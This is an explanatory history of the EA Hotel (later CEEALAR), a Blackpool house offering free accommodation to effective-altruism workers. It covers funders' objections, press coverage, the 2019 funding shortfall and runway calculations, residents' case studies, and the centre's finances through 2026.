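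Habryka was concerned about press coverage, the culture of the house and the lack of anyone to run it in the long term. He thought the hotel might attract young, dedicated people who were looking for guidance and would be easy targets for anyone seeking influence over them. It might also gather people whom employers and funders had rejected, and their frustration could lead to conflict with the rest of the movement. Colbourn replied that the average resident was about 28 and that residents kept up with the forum and travelled to events elsewhere. Habryka thought the hotel was more likely to do net harm than most projects he had recommended, though any harm would probably be small. He still considered all of his concerns fixable. He leaned towards a grant to cover the next year's costs and said he would likely recommend one in a coming round.

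Vollmer also wanted better vetting, because a hotel that gives away room and board is in effect making grants. Habryka worried that a high barrier would weaken the safety net for people who might need it, such as those who had criticised powerful institutions or whose last project had just failed. Vollmer came to agree that any changes should be small. McCluskey and the anonymous reader saw the low bar as a reason not to give, but Habryka, the grant-maker most sympathetic to the hotel, saw it as part of the hotel's purpose.

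Colbourn took the exchange as a good sign. He later wrote that it was largely why he had been too optimistic about funding when he bought the building next door with his own money. The hotel applied again in October. *Long-Term Future Fund*, Habryka's November announcement, listed 15 grants worth $471,000. The hotel was not among them, and the announcement gave no reasons for refusals. Size may have played a part, since the largest grant was $62,000 and a year at the hotel's recent net costs would have taken nearly $80,000. Habryka said in the comments that he wanted the fund to concentrate on smaller projects, although he was open to supporting organisations of two to six employees for longer.

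### The press coverage of 2018

Press coverage worried funders because it advertised free room and board to people with little connection to the movement. Habryka at first thought the organisers had been too eager for publicity. The EA Forum's *Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research* entry dates the first coverage, a review on the blog Slate Star Codex, to 21 August 2018 and The Economist's coverage to 8 September.

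Colbourn's account was quite different. The Economist had approached the hotel while he was on holiday, and he learned of the article three days before it went to press. He asked for more time but didn't get it. A reporter from The Times booked a phone call with him, but instead came to the door with a photographer at the scheduled time. She told him the paper would run the story anyway, so he let her in. After that, the hotel turned down about 20 requests, including chances to appear on national television, and few outsiders applied to stay. Habryka withdrew most of his criticism but still felt something had gone wrong.

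### Why EA Grants refused

EA Grants, CEA's programme for individuals and small projects, was already slow to decide in March, and the hotel was still in talks with it in October. Nicole Ross, the EA Grants evaluator, then explained in the comments under *EA Hotel Fundraiser 5* why she wasn't "excited to fund the EA Hotel's general costs". EA Grants didn't usually discuss refusals in public, but Colbourn had encouraged her to.

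She was concerned about the hotel's management, including how it chose guests and projects; about possible problems among people living together and the handling of a staffing issue; and about some of the hotel's past dealings with the press. She called the press situations very difficult but thought an excellent version of the hotel would have handled them better.

Colbourn found the last point a little unfair and asked what he should have done. Julia Wise of CEA answered that she had already told him of one mistake. He confirmed that he had missed a meeting with a communications adviser in London in 2018 because he was driving when the email arrived. He considered this irrelevant, since the meeting came after the articles. Wise agreed that the meeting concerned future enquiries. By then the hotel had gone a year without another press problem.

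Colbourn suspected a philosophical disagreement over the choice of guests but couldn't be sure, because he didn't know which guests or projects Ross had in mind. On communal living, he pointed out that universities house many students together. A reader replied that if a couple at the hotel broke up, both would probably stay, whereas in an ordinary shared flat one of them would move out.

Neither side described the staffing issue. Colbourn wrote that he couldn't say much publicly, but had understood at the time that the hotel had handled it appropriately after taking advice from prominent community members. Wise said she had repeatedly given him information about a situation she considered a problem, but had left the decision to him because CEA didn't think funders should issue ultimatums about a potential grantee's staff. Colbourn would have preferred to know that the issue could keep him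 from getting a grant.

Wise later added that she didn't think anything had gone badly wrong at the hotel. Most projects don't get EA Grants, and she wanted readers to see this as "the default happened". CEA had no objection to other people funding the hotel. Naik had predicted something like this in the spring. He expected institutions to wait for a longer track record, because paying for a building full of other people's projects would put their reputation at risk with every project. He thought individuals had less to fear and should therefore give first.

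Ross also offered to help the hotel find an excellent manager and to consider contributing to the salary, provided the hotel found its general funding elsewhere. Her offer addressed the weakness she and Habryka had both pointed to, but the hotel couldn't easily use it. The organisers wanted six months' runway before hiring, and in October they had almost none.

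## The October 2019 shortfall and how it was covered

On 25 October 2019 the organisers published *EA Hotel Fundraiser 5*, subtitled "Out of runway!". They had planned a new campaign for December, when many people in the movement choose their donations for the year, but the money wouldn't last that long. Several things that might have strengthened their case were unfinished, including the charity registration, an updated list of outputs and the search for a Community & Projects Manager. They wrote that even one month's funding would give them time to finish some of these. They also argued that closing then would waste an experiment when a fairly small sum would be enough to find out whether it had worked.

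In the comments, Colbourn warned that he would probably soon tell residents to start paying rent or leave from 1 December. He feared a "death spiral" in which departures raised the cost per person, which drove out more people.

The pandemic provided a rough test of this fear the next year, when it cut the average number of residents from about 17 to 11. By CEEALAR's accounts, the cost per person-day rose by about a fifth, from £12.20 to about £14.60. It would have reached roughly £18 if all the hotel's costs had been fixed, and only £13 if each departure had saved the £4,000 a year that Colbourn estimated in the spring. The increase probably wouldn't have emptied the building by itself, though residents who had come for the company might still have left.

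### Why the money ran out before December

The appeal gave no bank balance, but the organisers' update of 5 November suggests that the hotel would have run out of money around 12 November without new funding. By the time of the update it had received £13,500 of new funding, enough for a little over two and a half months, and the organisers expected to last until the beginning of February.

The hotel had planned for costs of £5,000 a month, but they had averaged £5,700 over the previous five months. The difference added up to £3,500, or about 18 days' costs. Even if the estimate had been right, the hotel would have run out of money at the end of November, before a December campaign could have raised anything.

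A commenter asked where the extra £700 a month had come from. Colbourn replied that the £5,000 was an estimate from earlier spending, and that costs varied with occupancy, staff hours and repairs. But late payment by residents probably explains most of the £700, since their £4,000 in back payments brought the monthly figure down to £5,100, only £100 above the plan.

Colbourn regretted not correcting the running total on the fundraising page sooner. He had considered covering the difference himself to hide the mistake, because he expected people to hold it against the hotel. He hoped some of them would appreciate his honesty.

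Gregory Lewis, a forum member, asked how the organisers had come to schedule their fundraising for after the money ran out, since a hotel's costs should be fairly steady and its runway easy to forecast. He was also concerned by reports that the hotel had bought the derelict building next door. It would need further investment before anyone could live there, so the purchase secured only an option to expand, at a time when reserves were low.

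Colbourn answered that he had bought the building for £47,000 with his own money. It had come up for auction, and he didn't want to lose the chance to connect it to the hotel. He thought it was a decent investment even if the hotel failed, because Blackpool property might rise in value over the next five to ten years. He conceded that giving the money to the hotel might have done more good, and that he had probably been "a little over-optimistic" about its funding prospects when he bought the building.

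This doesn't fully answer Lewis. The £47,000 would have covered the hotel's net costs for about nine months, from mid-November 2019 to the following August. Colbourn was entitled to prefer buying a building he could resell over making a gift he couldn't get back. But his savings were the hotel's only reserve, so spending them on the building next door left the hotel more exposed, even though its own account was untouched.

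### The first donations and the runway arithmetic

Donations came in quickly after the appeal and reached £9,500 by 5 November. One reader gave $1,000 and announced it in the comments so that others who were hesitating would know they weren't alone. Two more reported gifts of about the same size. If all three gifts were in dollars, they came to roughly £2,300, about a quarter of the total.

With the residents' £4,000, the total was £13,500, enough for 2.6 months at £5,100 a month. The organisers reported a runway of about three months, which fits if they still had a little money from before the appeal. The end date moved several times over the following year.

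| Date | How long the organisers expected the money to last |
|---|---|
| 25 October 2019 | "Out of runway", with notice likely for 1 December |
| A few days later | End of December |
| 5 November 2019 | Beginning of February 2020 |
| 22 November 2019 | Beginning of March 2020 |
| 27 November 2020 | End of May 2021 |

Moving the date from February to March required about £5,000. Individual gifts could have covered this, since Colbourn's count of other people's donations had risen by about £8,000 by the time of a later comment under *EA Hotel Fundraiser 6*.

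The organisers also tried to attract larger commitments. They offered to let a donor name a room in return for £500 a month for at least a year, and ten such sponsors would have covered nearly all of the shortfall. A significant donor who shared the hotel's values could have a seat on the board of trustees. (One commenter proposed that a sponsor should be able to rename the common room, which residents called the Octagon. It has ten sides.)

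One potential large donor, an anonymous reader called Open_Thinker, remained unconvinced. Open_Thinker claimed to be able to fund the hotel for over a year, which would have cost at least £68,000 at £5,700 a month. The reader wanted an estimate of how much good a donation would do compared with one to animal welfare or poverty relief, and had looked for the unpublished second part of the organisers' value calculation. Colbourn said he had put it off because the first part had been poorly received, and that nobody else had asked for it. He suggested that Open_Thinker put numbers into the existing formula. Open_Thinker replied that investors wouldn't accept a pitch that left them to finish the calculation.

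It is hard to know whether any estimate would have been enough, because Open_Thinker also thought the residents' measurable output was close to zero and that AI research already had plenty of money from companies such as DeepMind. A defender of the hotel replied that Open_Thinker was confusing making AI more capable with making it safe. Another reader pointed out that people tell well-funded projects they don't need more money and badly funded ones that their lack of money is concerning.

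Some sceptics may have kept quiet. Under *EA Hotel Fundraiser 6*, a commenter wrote that criticism felt antisocial when residents might lose their home, but that posting only praise would give readers a distorted picture. Saying nothing was the safest choice, but it left the hotel with neither money nor an explanation. Colbourn agreed that this was bad but thought it was temporary, because funding discussions were moving more slowly than they should.

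### The outputs and case studies

The organisers published the new list of outputs on 31 October. It included 46 forum posts since the hotel opened, up from 29 in March. That works out at about 1.7 posts per person-year since the spring, compared with 2.6 before. But residents had also published two papers, one on epidemiology and one on "wireheading", in which an AI system tampers with its own reward signal. They had held two AI safety workshops and a larger technical meeting at the hotel.

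Most entries now included the resident's estimate of how likely the work would have been to happen without the hotel. Max Carpendale, who wrote mainly about invertebrate welfare, gave five of his six posts a 50% chance and the other 25%. By these estimates, he would have written just under three of them anyway, so the hotel roughly doubled his output. An anonymous AI safety researcher gave one post a 50% chance and four others 1% each. Both residents' estimates imply much larger effects than Chris Leong had estimated for his own posts in March. The organisers acknowledged, though, that the percentages leave out whatever else the residents might have produced.

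On 22 November the EA Hotel followed with case studies of 14 residents and of RAISE, the AI safety course project. Linda Linsefors, an AI safety researcher, expected that she would have worked at about 30% of her Blackpool rate at home in Sweden, and would have organised none of her events. Carpendale thought there was a 75% chance that he would not have got his job at Animal Ethics, a charity, without the hotel. RAISE had closed by then, but the organisers counted it as a success of a kind because the hotel had given it eight more months to test its plan.

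The organisers presumably chose cases that made the hotel look useful. Without the hotel, at least six of the 14 residents would probably have spent most of their time on ordinary jobs or on research unrelated to the movement. In the January survey, only four of 19 had said they would otherwise have done something different.

Two of the cases can be compared with later events. Kris Gulati said the hotel had given him a year to apply to leading economics programmes instead of accepting a doctoral place at Nottingham or Manchester. CEEALAR reported in November 2020 that he had gone to Glasgow, so the gain in prestige he had hoped for was probably small. But he estimated that he had learned about twice as much mathematics and statistics as he would have elsewhere. Linsefors's case turned out better than the appeal had suggested. She later organised AI Safety Support, which she said probably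 wouldn't have existed without the hotel.

A reader asked whether the hotel was subsidising charities that paid too little for their staff to afford rent. Rethink Priorities replied that its salaries were more than enough and that its employees paid cost price. Carpendale said he had needed free accommodation between jobs and was now paying too.

### What £15,000, £60,000 and £100,000 would buy

The November appeal put the hotel's need at about £5,000 a month and offered donors three levels of funding:

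- £15,000 would cover three months and allow the organisers to recruit a Community & Projects Manager. Added to the existing runway, it would bring the hotel to the six months they wanted before hiring.
- £60,000 would pay for eight free places for a year, plus 18 free stays of six weeks for new applicants.
- £100,000 would provide a standard non-profit runway and more free places over the next 18 months.

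The middle option provides 524 weeks of free accommodation. At the organisers' price of £80 a week for hospitality and £30 for the stipend, that costs about £57,600. It would support an average of ten people at a time, so in a house of 17 the other seven would have to pay for their own stays. This was considerably less generous than the original offer, which made stays free for nearly everyone.

Without more money, the organisers expected to start giving notice in less than three months. They would first keep the building open at cost price, probably without management and some of the amenities, which would turn it into a large shared house. If that failed, they would rent it to someone else or sell it. They hoped that successful former residents would eventually support the hotel. In October they thought this might take two to five years, and in November they wrote three to five.

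CEEALAR's next post, *EA Hotel Fundraiser 8* (January 2020), was much less about money. It showed life at the hotel in 100 pictures and 1,000 words, with shared dinners, talks, games and walks on the beach, followed by testimonials. It received 102 points on the forum, compared with 44 for the detailed pitch in November.

### How the hotel got through 2020

The hotel never gave the December notice. In a later comment under *EA Hotel Fundraiser 5*, Colbourn wrote that the hotel had general funding for the next few months and was hiring a Community & Projects Manager and an Operations Manager. The comment probably dates from early 2020, because the November appeal was still raising money to hire the Community & Projects Manager. CEA, which had been waiting to hear whether the hotel could afford to go ahead, was now helping with recruitment.

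Nicole Ross had offered to consider contributing to a manager's salary, but this was no longer possible because CEA was winding down EA Grants. Colbourn asked other donors to top up the two salaries, each worth about £21,500 a year including room and food, or more than four months of the hotel's shortfall.

Colbourn did not say who had provided the general funding, how much they had given or when. The accounts show that the hotel spent £59,800 from November 2019 to October 2020, of which residents paid £6,100. It needed the remaining £53,700 from other sources, or about £4,500 a month, a little less than the organisers had forecast. Residents' payments did not close the gap because they fell from about £2.90 per person-day to £1.50, despite the stricter payment rule.

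By late November 2020 the hotel also had enough money for another six months. Paying the year's bills and building that reserve would have required roughly £80,000 in new money after the October appeal. The £9,500 reported on 5 November and the later rise in Colbourn's count account for less than £18,000 of that. The remaining £60,000 or more must have come from other gifts, from Colbourn himself, or from both. Some of it may have come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had given the hotel over $80,000 by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's entry on the hotel. That total doesn't show whether any of the money arrived in time to help in 2020.

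### From the EA Hotel to CEEALAR

The hotel was registered as a charity on 3 June 2020, according to Open Charities' *Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research*. The organisers had changed the name because people associated "hotel" with profit. Tax relief applied to gifts from 6 December 2019, so people who had already given in response to the October and November appeals did not get it. CEEALAR still had funding problems in late 2023, when the organisers reported on its forum page, *Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research*, that it had costs of £12,500 a month for about 20 residents and a runway of about three months. Colbourn offered to match up to £25,000 in donations, and CEEALAR calculated that the resulting £50,000 would keep it open until the end of May.

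By August 2025 CEEALAR had expanded into the adjoining building, raising its capacity by 70%, and hired its first paid full-time director, Attila Ujvari. Colbourn remained chair of the trustees. Late that year CEEALAR had about four months' runway, a roof at risk of collapse and a £330,000 funding gap for 2026. Institutions provided 84% of its budget, whereas in 2019 Colbourn, small donors and residents had paid for nearly everything. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $885,000 for CEEALAR, part of which depends on matching donations. The rest would cover about 22 months at CEEALAR's 2026 budget of $355,000 a year.
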